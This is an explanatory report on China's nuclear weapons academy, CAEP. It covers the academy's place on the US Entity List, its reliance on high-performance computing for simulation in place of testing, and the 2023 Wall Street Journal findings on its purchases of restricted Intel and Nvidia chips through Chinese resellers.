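# The China Academy of Engineering Physics and its purchases of restricted US computer chips

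## The academy and its place on the US Entity List, 1958 to 2020

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP, or "the academy") is the research complex that designs China's nuclear weapons. Its main site is at Mianyang, in the south-western province of Sichuan, and it has institutes in Beijing and other cities. In June 1997 the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that nobody may supply with goods covered by US export rules without a licence. In January 2023 Lin and Strumpf (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* that the academy had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020, through resellers in China. The list covers less than its reputation as a "blacklist" suggests, and whether anyone broke the law by selling the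 chips depends on what it covers.

### From the Ninth Institute to Mianyang

China began its nuclear weapons programme in January 1955 and at first counted on Soviet help. Under a 1957 accord, Moscow was to supply a prototype atomic bomb and related technical data. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, a history built on Chinese memoirs, blogs and official publications, traces the academy back to two bodies from 1958. The Ninth Bureau ran weapons development and the building of a base in Qinghai province, on the Tibetan plateau. The Ninth Institute in Beijing, which was part of the bureau, was to receive and study the Soviet material. Moscow withdrew its promise in June 1959 and never sent the prototype, so the institute's physicists had to design a bomb themselves. In February 1964 the bureau and the institute merged into the Ninth Academy, a name still listed as an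 alias on the US Entity List. China tested its first atomic bomb that October.

A second group of theorists, at the Institute of Atomic Energy, had been working on fusion since the end of 1960 so that the bomb designers could concentrate on fission. In January 1965 the government moved this group into the academy, and its leading physicist, Yu Min, became a deputy director of the academy's theoretical division. The target was a one-megaton warhead weighing about one tonne, ready to test in 1968. The academy was ahead of schedule. By Zhang's account, China tested its first hydrogen device on 28 December 1966, two years and two months after the atomic bomb, and completed the series with a much larger test in June 1967.

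The academy's administration had already moved from Beijing to Qinghai in March 1965. The theorists who stayed in Beijing kept the old name, Ninth Institute, and their successor is the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM). *Mianyang / Zitong*, a guide page by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how China built a second set of nuclear facilities in the late 1960s under its "third line" policy of moving critical defence works into the remote interior. The Mianyang site grew out of that move and became the academy's headquarters in the 1980s, when the academy also took its present name.

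The fullest recent description of the academy by an outsider is Hecker (2026), *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997 and took a delegation to Mianyang in October 1994. The visitors found rather primitive facilities, some of them hidden in the hills for fear of Soviet bombing. They did not know that the academy was carrying out a nuclear test that same week at Lop Nur, in the far north-west. China stopped testing in 1996, after 45 or 46 explosions, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. The academy then turned to stockpile stewardship, which requires powerful computers because it keeps warheads reliable through experiments and computer simulation instead of test explosions.

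Hecker now estimates that the academy has 23,000 staff, roughly 10,000 of them technical professionals. The academy has its own graduate school in Beijing, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021, so it depends less on universities for recruits.

The academy has about a dozen institutes, most of them in or near Mianyang. The Institute of Materials is the largest, according to its own student recruitment notice, the China Academy of Engineering Physics' *中国工程物理研究院材料研究所 2016年校园招聘*. It dates from 1969 and develops, makes, stores and retires key components of China's strategic weapons, so the academy is a manufacturer as well as a design bureau. The machining institute dates from 1958 and has more than 1,000 staff, according to its admissions notice, the China Academy of Engineering Physics' *中国工程物理研究院机械制造工艺研究所机械工程博/硕士点2026级招生简介*. A third institute, for nuclear physics and chemistry, operates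 a research reactor and accelerator neutron sources, according to a partner's page, Tsinghua University's *中国工程物理研究院核物理与化学研究所* (2019). IAPCM, in Beijing, is small by comparison. Hecker counts 400 specialized technical staff and over 100 researchers there, who do the theory, modelling and calculations for warhead design.

The academy's chain of command is harder to establish. Hecker says it reports to the General Armaments Department of the People's Liberation Army. But the army dissolved that department in its 2016 reorganization and passed most of its functions to a new Equipment Development Department under the Central Military Commission, so his description is probably out of date.

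China has an estimated 600 nuclear warheads, with more in production, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the regular count by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### How the Entity List works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Many of the restrictions are product controls, which depend on what a product can do. For example, a computer above a certain performance needs a licence for export to certain countries, whoever is buying. The Entity List is an end-user control, so a seller may need a licence for even an ordinary office PC if the customer is on the list.

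The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) sets out the procedure for listing an organization. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes the decision. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. The committee can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to change or remove one. Each entry specifies which goods need a licence and how BIS will treat licence applications. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) widened twelve Chinese entries to cover all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a scope the academy's entry had from the start.

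"All items subject to the EAR" is a defined legal category that covers anything physically in the United States, even in transit, and anything of US origin, wherever it is in the world. Foreign-made goods can also be covered, in two ways.

A foreign-made product bound for China is generally subject to the EAR if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25 per cent of its value. Parts and software count towards that share only if they would themselves need a licence for China, and many ordinary components would not.

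The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020, the general version of the rule applied only if both the technology and the resulting product were sensitive enough for national security controls. Ordinary graphics cards usually were not. That year BIS wrote a much wider version for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to cover chips that foreign factories made with American software or equipment. That version applied only to Entity List entries that referred to it, and the academy's entry of June 2020 did not.

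Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, in California, and a contractor manufactures them in Taiwan. A GPU that passes through an American warehouse on its way to China is subject to the EAR, but one that goes straight from Taiwan to a Chinese distributor may well not be. Lin and Strumpf's article also notes that many US-designed chips come from factories overseas, which can put them beyond US rules. An American name on a chip in the academy's possession therefore does not prove an offence. One would also need to know where the chip was made and what route it took.

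The 1997 version of the restriction covered exports from the United States and re-exports from one foreign country to another. By 2020 it also covered a "transfer (in-country)", meaning a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. A dealer in Chengdu who sells the academy a chip subject to the EAR therefore needs a US licence, even though both parties are Chinese and the chip never leaves Sichuan. BIS can enforce this requirement only if it learns of the sale.

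### The listing of June 1997

The academy was among the first organizations on the Entity List, and the timing of its listing had a lot to do with supercomputer sales to Russia. In 1996 the American firm Silicon Graphics sold two supercomputers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that the company said it had not known its customer made weapons. Washington had by then relaxed its product controls so far that most commercially available computers needed no specific approval. A second Russian laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained an IBM supercomputer through a purchase in Europe. Both sales led to criminal investigations. Congress, also worried about the number of supercomputers reaching China, pressed the Clinton administration to publish the names of weapons laboratories so that exporters could no longer claim ignorance.

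The administration had been slow to act. *Sites in 5 Countries Identified with Weapons Proliferation* (Odessey, 1997), an article for the government's information agency, described years of argument between departments. The State Department did not want to offend the countries concerned, and the intelligence agencies did not want to expose their sources. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, had set up the Entity List in February 1997, but it had only two names before 30 June, one Israeli and one Indian.

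On that day, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) added weapons and nuclear research centres in Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel to the list. The entry for the "Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics", as US documents call it, included the alternative name Ninth Academy. It also listed eleven Southwest institutes, a special materials factory and the Southwest Computing Center, all in or near Mianyang, as well as the High Power Laser Laboratory in Shanghai and IAPCM in Beijing. IAPCM, which does the warhead calculations, has therefore been on the list as long as the academy itself.

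Accounts differ on why the academy is on the list. Lin and Strumpf write in the Journal that it was listed "because of its nuclear work". A version common online says it was listed for collaborating with Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories, the centre of that country's uranium enrichment programme. The 1997 documents favour the Journal's account. The rule gives no reason for any single entry, but *BXA Facts Entities* (1997), a fact sheet the Bureau of Export Administration issued with it, gives one reason for all of them. In a statement there, William Reinsch, the under secretary in charge, said the listed bodies were involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them. Neither document mentions a link between the academy and Pakistan. The Khan laboratory has a separate entry in the same rule, and this may be where the story started.

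The published reason for listing the academy is its own weapons work, which would have been enough to justify the decision. Pakistan may also have played a part. Hecker recalls that much of Washington in the mid-1990s worried about Chinese links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes, and the agencies had reasons to keep their evidence secret.

American officials were divided over the academy in those years. The US weapons laboratories began holding workshops with Chinese nuclear institutes in 1996 on securing nuclear material and verifying arms agreements, and joint projects began in 1997, the year the academy was listed. Those contacts ended in 1999, after a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs, while the academy remained on the Entity List.

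Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons proliferation, called the list "a baby step" that came too late to stop organizations that already had their supercomputers. Reinsch conceded that the list was not comprehensive and told exporters that they still had to find out who their customers were. End-user controls make sellers responsible for this check, so their effectiveness depends on how much sellers know about their buyers.

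### The rule of June 2020

For 23 years, only the details of the academy's entry changed. In May 2001, the amendment *Export administration regulations* added the alias "902 Institute" for the Southwest Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, and BIS amended the entry several more times between 2010 and 2012. Until 2020, BIS reviewed licence applications case by case, so approval was possible.

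In its rule of 5 June 2020, BIS changed the review policy to a presumption of denial, under which it rejects an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. It also added three addresses to the entry: 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, and 6 Huayuan Road and 1 Fenghao East Road in Beijing. Addresses are useful because a company that has never heard of the "Southwest Institute of Fluid Physics" can still check a parcel's destination against the list.

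Lin and Strumpf report that Commerce added 17 aliases for the academy at the same time, but the texts of the rules do not support this. The entry as reissued in June 2020 lists 17 aliases, including IAPCM, but 16 were already in the 1997 entry and the "902 Institute" was added in the 2001 amendment. BIS's summary of its changes mentions the addresses, a corrected postcode, the new review policy and a cross-reference, but no new names.

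The new entries were ten separate organizations that BIS described as owned by, operated by or directly affiliated with the academy. BIS listed them for procuring US-origin items for activities contrary to American interests. Their license requirements had the same scope and presumption of denial as the academy's.

Judging by their names, four of the ten are research centres. The best known are the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research (HPSTAR) and the Beijing Computational Science Research Center, which have addresses in neighbouring buildings in the same Beijing software park. The other two are the Chengdu Fine Optical Engineering Research Center and the Peac Institute of Multiscale Science. The names of HPSTAR and the computational centre would not suggest weapons work to an American seller, and the academy's own entry did not mention them.

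The other six are companies. Judging by their names, China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation, Sichuan Dingcheng Material Trade and Sichuan Zhonghe Import and Export Trade appear to be trading firms, while Beijing Jincheng Huanyu Electronics, Sichuan Haitian New Technology Group and Skyeye Laser Technology appear to be technology businesses. Four of the six gave the academy's address in Mianyang, 64 Mianshan Road, as one of their addresses. China Jiuyuan also used both of the academy's Beijing addresses and had three aliases, including "China Long Term Material Trading Company".

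BIS did not publish what the ten had bought, from whom or in what quantity, so the rule does not show whether they bought computer chips. It does show that by the middle of 2020, two and a half years before the Journal's article, the US government knew the academy was obtaining American products through affiliates with other names. The government responded by adding those names to the list. Listing makes it harder for an identified affiliate to buy American products, but does little to stop an independent dealer from buying chips on the open market and reselling them. In November 2020, five months after the rule took effect, the academy called for bids to supply computing systems containing Intel and Nvidia chips.

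## How the academy uses high-performance computing

Weapons designers depended on calculation long before nuclear testing stopped. In *Strategy-oriented founding of computational mathematics in China*, Wang (2025) closely links the discipline's origins to the bomb programme. While China was still testing, designers could check their calculations against explosions. In 1994 Du Xiangwan, then a vice-president of the academy, told Hecker that China would certainly sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, but only after a few more explosions. China signed in 1996, and since then the academy has had to assess its warheads without detonating one.

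IAPCM, the academy's institute for theory and calculation, does much of that work. Hecker visited it on the same trip and was surprised by how well its scientists knew the outside world. The head of computational physics had spent a year at Yale, and some of his colleagues had met fusion researchers from Los Alamos at a recent American conference.

### Simulation in place of tests

The most detailed public account of how computers replace tests is the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of computing for the US weapons programme. China has published little about its own weapons codes, so the study can suggest what kind of work the academy does but can't confirm the details.

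A simulation code divides an object into small cells and calculates how matter and energy move between them in tiny time steps. Some of the processes in a warhead are too fine to compute or too poorly understood, so programmers approximate them with formulas that contain adjustable numbers. They calibrate the code by setting these numbers so that it reproduces the results of past tests. A calibrated code works well for small departures from a tested design. It may be wrong if the design changes more than that, if a factory starts making a part differently, or if the materials have aged.

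Small errors matter because a nuclear weapon amplifies energy so strongly. Fissioning a kilogram of plutonium releases about 20 million times as much energy as detonating a kilogram of TNT, so a slight disturbance at an early stage can greatly change the final yield.

Britain and the United States both use old test data in their simulations, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication. The academy has run so few tests that it has far less data for calibrating its simulations than the American laboratories do. It can stay close to the designs it tested or try to replace adjustable formulas with better physics, which takes more computing. Laboratory experiments help with the second approach by checking one piece of the physics at a time, such as how an explosive burns or how a metal behaves under a shock.

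A laboratory also has to run its codes many times. Each stage of a weapon must deliver enough energy to start the next, and designers build in a margin in case it delivers less than they expect. To find out how large the margin is, they vary the uncertain inputs from run to run and see where the weapon would fail. The National Academies note that this work could require capacity, the ability to do many calculations, as well as the largest single machines. Even a modest cluster of ordinary processors can therefore be useful to a weapons laboratory.

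### The physics and the processors

Metals flow like liquids under the pressures inside an exploding weapon, so the whole calculation involves fluid dynamics. The flow is faster than sound and full of shock waves, across which pressure and density jump over a very short distance. The chemical explosive alone is demanding to simulate, because the zone in which it reacts is typically hundredths of a millimetre thick, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the device. The American laboratories told the National Academies committee that a predictive three-dimensional calculation would need billions to trillions of cells for the explosive.

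Radiation often takes the most computing time to simulate. At every point in space, the code must track the directions and energies of neutrons, which makes six dimensions: three for position, two for direction and one for energy. With 100 divisions along each dimension, a spatial grid of a million cells becomes a table of a trillion values, which the code must update at every time step. X-rays pose a similar problem.

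The code also requires data on how each material responds, such as how dense a metal becomes at a given pressure and temperature. Plutonium is especially difficult to model because its crystal structure changes several times as it heats up. Researchers get some of the data from experiments and, increasingly, the rest from quantum-mechanical calculations.

IAPCM publishes some of its work on radiation. *JMCT Monte Carlo Simulation Analysis of BEAVRS and SG-III Shielding*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, describes a code that simulates how neutrons, photons and electrons move through matter, using random numbers to determine what happens to each particle. The team applied it to a standard model of a power reactor and to the radiation shielding around one of the academy's lasers. Neutrons obey the same equations in a reactor and a warhead, but a paper of this kind doesn't show what else the institute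 uses such codes for.

GPUs suit many of these problems because a simulation repeats the same arithmetic for millions of cells, particles or atoms. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores, whereas a GPU has thousands of simpler ones that can do the same operation on different data at once. *86 PFLOPS Deep Potential Molecular Dynamics simulation of 100 million atoms* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a program for simulating atoms ran up to 39 times faster with GPUs than without them on the same number of computers, and seven times faster for the same electrical power.

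Other programs gain less. Some save computation by using small cells only where more detail is needed, but this makes the data irregular, which modern machines process less efficiently. Particle transport can also be difficult. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *2024年度NSAF联合基金项目指南*, a 2024 call from a fund it runs with the academy, sought new transport algorithms for Chinese-made supercomputers with mixed types of processor, because the traditional ones parallelize badly.

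### Inertial confinement fusion

An inertial confinement fusion (ICF) experiment involves most of this physics. Powerful lasers heat a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, either directly or by filling a surrounding case with X-rays. The capsule's surface blows outwards and drives the rest inwards. If the fuel becomes dense and hot enough, it fuses before it flies apart. Ignition occurs when the fusion itself heats the fuel enough to keep the reaction going.

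The academy has a research centre for laser fusion. Its largest laser in 2017, SG-III, had 48 beams and delivered about 200 kilojoules, according to *Status of the ICF program in China* (Zheng, 2017). The laser concentrates this energy on a tiny target within a few billionths of a second. Zheng gives the programme's goal as ignition, and an earlier paper from IAPCM, *Advances in the national inertial fusion program of China* (2013), gives a planned date of around 2020. In December 2022 the US Energy Department announced that the National Ignition Facility, a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had obtained more energy from fusion than its beams delivered to the target.

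The civilian case for ICF research is that a power station based on it would run on hydrogen fuel and emit no carbon dioxide. A weapons laboratory can use an ICF capsule to produce, on a very small scale, conditions that otherwise occur only in a thermonuclear explosion. Scientists can predict the result with a code, fire the laser and compare the prediction with the measurements. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, told Lin and Strumpf that countries use ICF to refine the codes they use to maintain their stockpiles. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies called the insight into weapons a primary driver of the research. Both had read academy papers that the Journal had collected.

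The American laser is openly used for both energy and weapons research. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* reports 408 laser shots in the 2017 fiscal year, of which 165 were for the science behind the stockpile and 135 were for work towards ignition. China publishes no such breakdown for SG-III, so the subject of an academy paper about ICF doesn't by itself show whether the research concerns energy, weapons or both.

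Even this one small capsule is hard to simulate. According to the National Academies, a full three-dimensional calculation that included the grain of the capsule's shell was still impractical in 2023, and researchers had to assume that the implosion was symmetrical about an axis.

### Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2, China's best-known supercomputer of the 2010s, ran on American chips. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, built it for the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou. Its 16,000 nodes, each in effect a separate computer, contained 80,000 Intel chips in total. Each node had two Xeon processors and three Xeon Phi coprocessors, which handled parallel arithmetic much as GPUs do.

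In June 2013 Tianhe-2 ran the standard benchmark for supercomputers at 33.86 petaflops, or 33.86 million billion calculations per second. It was almost twice as fast as its nearest rival, the Titan machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and it stayed at the top of the world ranking until June 2016.

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List (*Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015). BIS's stated reason was that NUDT had used American chips and boards to build Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The four bodies became subject to the same terms that then applied to the academy, including case-by-case review of licence applications.

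The Guangzhou centre had planned to double Tianhe-2's capacity with more Intel chips, but the US government refused Intel an export licence. NUDT then developed the upgrade, Tianhe-2A, with its own coprocessor, the Matrix-2000, in place of the Xeon Phi.

Data Center Dynamics suggested that the refusal may have backfired by leading China to invest in its own chips, which it used in Sunway TaihuLight, the machine that took over first place in 2016 with 93 petaflops. The refusal may have strengthened the case for Chinese chips, but it can't have been the origin of TaihuLight's processor. TaihuLight entered the ranking 14 months after the refusal became public in April 2015, and a new processor normally takes years to develop, so China must have started on it earlier.

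The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not firmly connect Tianhe-2 with the academy. It published no evidence for the suspected calculations and did not name the people running them. In 2019 it described the suspected use as "nuclear explosive simulation" and military simulation, but still wrote only that the machines were "believed" to support such work. Lin and Strumpf wrote, more strongly, that according to BIS, researchers in China had used Tianhe-2 for these calculations.

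They also report that IAPCM researchers wrote in 2017 about the key role of Intel chips in Tianhe-2 and in the analysis of nuclear reactors. This links the academy's theorists to Tianhe-2, but through reactor physics rather than weapons work. IAPCM simulates warheads, so it is an obvious candidate for the weapons calculations BIS had in mind, but none of these documents proves that it ran them on Tianhe-2.

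Unlike the academy, NUDT was not on the Entity List when it built Tianhe-2. If IAPCM did run weapons codes on the machine, it had access to thousands of American processors without buying any. BIS found in 2019 that NUDT had continued to obtain goods after it was listed, using another name and four addresses that were not on the list.

### The Summit simulation of 2020

In November 2020, Han Wang of IAPCM's Laboratory of Computational Physics was one of eight researchers who won the Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award in high-performance computing. The team had simulated more than 100 million atoms on Summit, a US Energy Department supercomputer at Oak Ridge. The other seven worked at Peking University, Princeton, the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2020) named IAPCM among the winning institutions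 when it announced the prize.

The team wanted to simulate the motion of atoms with the accuracy of quantum mechanics. The usual method calculates how the electrons behave, derives the force on each atom, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats the process. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy*, point out that the fastest supercomputer of 2019 was about 550 times as powerful as that of 2006, yet the number of atoms that could be simulated had grown only eightfold.

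Their method, Deep Potential, does the quantum calculations in advance on small samples and trains a neural network to reproduce the results. The network takes the positions of an atom's neighbours, out to a fixed distance, and estimates the atom's contribution to the total energy:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

The force on an atom then follows from how the total energy changes when the atom moves. Each contribution to that energy depends only on nearby atoms, so doubling the number of atoms only about doubles the computation.

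Each Summit node had six Nvidia V100 GPUs, according to The Next Platform (2020), a computing news site. The academy asked for four V100s in its tender of November 2020. Jia and colleagues used 27,360 of Summit's V100s, on 4,560 nodes, to simulate a block of 127 million copper atoms. The program reached 91 petaflops at full numerical precision, and 275 petaflops when it did the heaviest arithmetic with less precise numbers. At the higher speed, it could simulate 2.5 nanoseconds of the atoms' motion per day.

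This was open, published research, and there is no sign that anyone involved broke a rule. Wang's name on the paper doesn't establish that he worked on Summit directly. The benefit was mutual, as Wang was the first author of the 2018 paper that introduced DeePMD-kit, the software the team adapted for Summit.

The prize-winning runs simulated copper and water, and the team proposed applications including batteries, radiation damage and the spread of cracks. Similar methods could help a weapons laboratory, which needs to know how metals deform and how fast explosives react, but so could much of materials science. The work is relevant to export controls because an institute on the Entity List shared in results computed on more than 27,000 American GPUs without having to buy any chips. The software is open source, so the academy's other institutes can download it and run it on whatever GPUs they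 have.

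## What the Wall Street Journal found in January 2023

Liza Lin and Dan Strumpf published their investigation on 29 January 2023. They worked from the academy's procurement records and research papers by its scientists. The records show what the academy set out to buy and from what kind of seller, and the papers show which chips its scientists used.

### The purchases

Lin and Strumpf found in the procurement records that the academy had obtained American-designed chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. That period starts at about the time of the June 2020 rule, so BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence for any sale that needed one. The academy bought the chips from resellers in China. Some came inside complete computing systems, and many went to the academy's laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field used in much ordinary engineering as well as in weapons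 work.

A tender is only a request for bids, but Lin and Strumpf write that official documents showed small Chinese companies fulfilling most of the tenders, for uses that included supercomputing. They do not name the companies or say whether they saw an award notice or proof of delivery for each purchase. The Wire China, a news magazine that studied similar records in 2026, cautions that an award identifies the winning bidder but does not show that the goods arrived. Still, the academy is unlikely to have kept ordering for two and a half years if its suppliers repeatedly failed to deliver.

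In September 2022 the academy also asked for bids to service circuit boards designed by the US company Cadence Design Systems, and it sought integrated circuits from other American makers. Cadence told the Journal that it follows all US export rules, including those on Entity List companies.

Some outlets that retold the story added details about how the academy got the chips. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) says the academy probably used "back channels and shell companies". Thubron's *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban* says it shopped on the online marketplaces Taobao and AliExpress. Lin and Strumpf reported neither. They wrote that anyone could find versions of the same chips on Taobao. They mentioned shell companies only in a general remark by Gregory Allen, a former Defense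 Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said that China's military and its suppliers can use them to get around end-user restrictions. The academy had affiliates with other names, as the 2020 rule showed, but nothing in the Journal's account suggests that it controlled these resellers.

### Ordinary chips, restricted because of the buyer

Lin and Strumpf name three kinds of chip: Intel's Xeon Gold server processors; Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, sold mainly to gamers; and Nvidia's V100, a GPU for data centres. Most of the chips were made with processes labelled 7 to 14 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, which fits more circuitry into the same area. In early 2023, Chinese factories still found many such chips hard to mass-produce.

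None of the academy's chips came from a generation launched in the previous two years, though Data Center Dynamics called them "cutting-edge". The V100 was the most powerful chip that Lin and Strumpf named, and it was already ageing when the academy asked for it. Nvidia's Chinese data sheet for the V100 dates from July 2017. According to Wccftech, a hardware news site, the contractor TSMC made the chip on a 12-nanometre process. By November 2020, Nvidia had been selling its successor, the A100, for about six months.

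Most of what the academy bought was ordinary merchandise, restricted because the academy was the buyer. An engineering firm in Chengdu could have bought the same Xeon servers and GeForce cards without a licence. The US limits on advanced AI chips came in October 2022, almost two years after the tender for the V100s. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official who now practises trade law, told The Wire China that for a listed buyer the licence rule is the same "if it's a toothbrush or server", provided the item was made in the United States or shipped from there.

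Ordinary chips can be useful in a laboratory. The Register points out that Nvidia built the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card that appears in the academy's research, around the same chip as the Tesla P40, a data-centre product. The two differ in memory, clock speed and the number of active processing units. A control based on the product would have to distinguish between these two similar cards, whereas the Entity List covers both if they are subject to US rules.

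### The tender of November 2020

The tender that Lin and Strumpf describe in most detail was for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s.

Physics codes usually calculate in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits so that rounding errors do not build up over millions of steps. The later data sheet from Nvidia (2019) gives the V100's peak speed in double precision as 7, 7.8 or 8.2 teraflops, depending on the version. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. For four chips, the slowest and fastest versions give:

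4 × 7 = 28 teraflops

4 × 8.2 = 32.8 teraflops

Tianhe-2, the Guangzhou supercomputer built with Intel chips, had a theoretical peak of 54,902 teraflops, according to TOP500 (2013), the world ranking of supercomputers. Nvidia's figures are peaks too, so this is a fairer comparison than Tianhe-2's measured speed:

54,902 ÷ 32.8 ≈ 1,670

54,902 ÷ 28 ≈ 1,960

At peak speed, the four V100s would have been between 1,700 and 2,000 times slower than a machine seven years older. The same ranking includes a computer at AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, with a peak of 371 teraflops, at least eleven times that of the four V100s.

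The other 105 chips would have added to the total, but Lin and Strumpf do not name the models. If all 49 Nvidia chips had been the fastest version of the V100, they would have reached 402 teraflops. A good server processor of 2020 could add one or two teraflops, so 60 of them might have contributed up to 120. A generous upper limit for the whole order is therefore about 520 teraflops, just under one per cent of Tianhe-2's peak. The true figure was probably far lower, because gaming cards run much more slowly in double precision. An order of this size would equip a laboratory or several research groups, but it would be too small for a leading supercomputer.

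However, comparing peak speeds gives only a rough guide to the work two machines can do. On HPCG (2014), a benchmark that resembles many physical simulations more closely than the standard one does, Tianhe-2 reached only 0.58 petaflops (580 teraflops), about one per cent of its peak. Researchers also have to share a national supercomputer, but they can run their own cluster day and night, which suits the many repeated runs that weapons work requires. The academy may also have wanted the V100s for machine learning, which needs less precise arithmetic. Nvidia rates a single V100 at 112 to 130 teraflops at that lower precision.

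Lin and Strumpf also give no quantities for the other tenders, so nobody can work out from their article how much computing power the academy gained in total.

Small orders like these were typical of Chinese defence buyers, at least in public records. *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and no orders for high-end Chinese-designed AI chips. But the study covered only purchases that the buyers chose to publish, and the most sensitive ones are presumably the least likely to appear.

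### The research papers

Lin and Strumpf also found at least 34 papers from the previous decade in which academy researchers mentioned using American chips, for tasks such as analysing data and generating algorithms. Nuclear experts told them the research in at least seven could have applications in maintaining a weapons stockpile. Six were about ICF, the laser fusion research, and the seventh was about fluid dynamics and the mechanics of explosions. The most recent appeared in August 2022.

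Some of the equipment was modest consumer hardware. A paper from March 2022 describes work with an Intel Core i7-7800X processor and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, both of which went on sale in 2017.

The academy had made no secret of these papers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*. They are better evidence of use than any tender, but weaker evidence of how the chips arrived. Some of the 34 papers may describe computers bought long before 2020. The academy's scientists also write with outside colleagues, whose universities may own the equipment. The experts judged what the research could be used for, and did not conclude that anyone had used these particular calculations on a warhead. The academy would not publish its actual weapons calculations. It did not respond to the Journal's questions.

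Nvidia replied that the chips in the academy's research were general-purpose graphics chips found in consumer products such as PCs, and that no company could track where each of millions of PCs ends up. This is a fair answer for the GTX 1080 Ti, but not for the V100s in the tender. Nvidia describes the V100 in its data sheet as the flagship of its data-centre platform, and the card has no fan because it relies on the airflow inside a server. Far fewer customers buy such a product, so a supplier could reasonably ask who they are.

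### From the maker to the academy

Lin and Strumpf did not trace any single chip through the market, but a typical route would run from the maker to a distributor, then a reseller, then the company that wins the academy's tender. The companies along this route differ in what they know about the chip's destination and in their risk of punishment.

Nvidia and Intel know which distributors and computer manufacturers they have sold to. They may learn who wants a large order of servers, but they are unlikely to know who will own a single graphics card. BIS's *General Prohibitions* forbid anyone without a licence to "knowingly" supply goods subject to US export rules to a barred user. The regulations' definition of knowledge, as quoted by the law firm MassPoint, includes awareness that something is highly probable, which the authorities can infer if a company deliberately avoids the facts. In its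 guidance, BIS tells exporters that they may normally rely on what a customer tells them, but must investigate if they see a "red flag", such as a buyer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for. They must also not "self-blind", for instance by having their sales staff discourage customers from mentioning the end use.

Current US regulations forbid US persons, including companies, from knowingly supporting the design or production of nuclear explosives in China. The ban applies even when the support involves items not otherwise subject to the regulations, which may include chips made in Taiwan.

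Distributors sell in bulk and know their resellers, but generally not the resellers' customers. Chipmakers try to control later sales by contract. The Wire China found a letter on a Beijing reseller's website in which an Nvidia executive approved the reseller to sell data-centre products, subject to restrictions on destinations, end users and end use. Another reseller told the magazine that it had signed an agreement not to supply blacklisted customers. Intel told the Journal that it complies with export regulations and sanctions and that its distributors and customers must do so too, but its reply gave no information about how it checks on them. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so the contractual restrictions may end once an authorized reseller sells to an independent dealer.

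A small reseller may see only a company name and a delivery address. It may never have heard of the US rules, though they can apply to it too.

The winning bidder, by contrast, has answered the academy's tender and knows who the customer is. If the chip is subject to US rules, the bidder needs a licence to hand it over, under the Entity List section of the BIS regulations. The bidder may be in breach even before delivery, because it will often buy the chips after winning the contract, and the rules also prohibit buying goods with knowledge that a violation is about to occur. In its answers to exporters' questions, BIS adds that even an unaffiliated company is probably breaking the rules if it acts as an agent or front for a listed organization. If the bidder tells its supplier where the chips are going and the supplier still sells them, the supplier is liable too.

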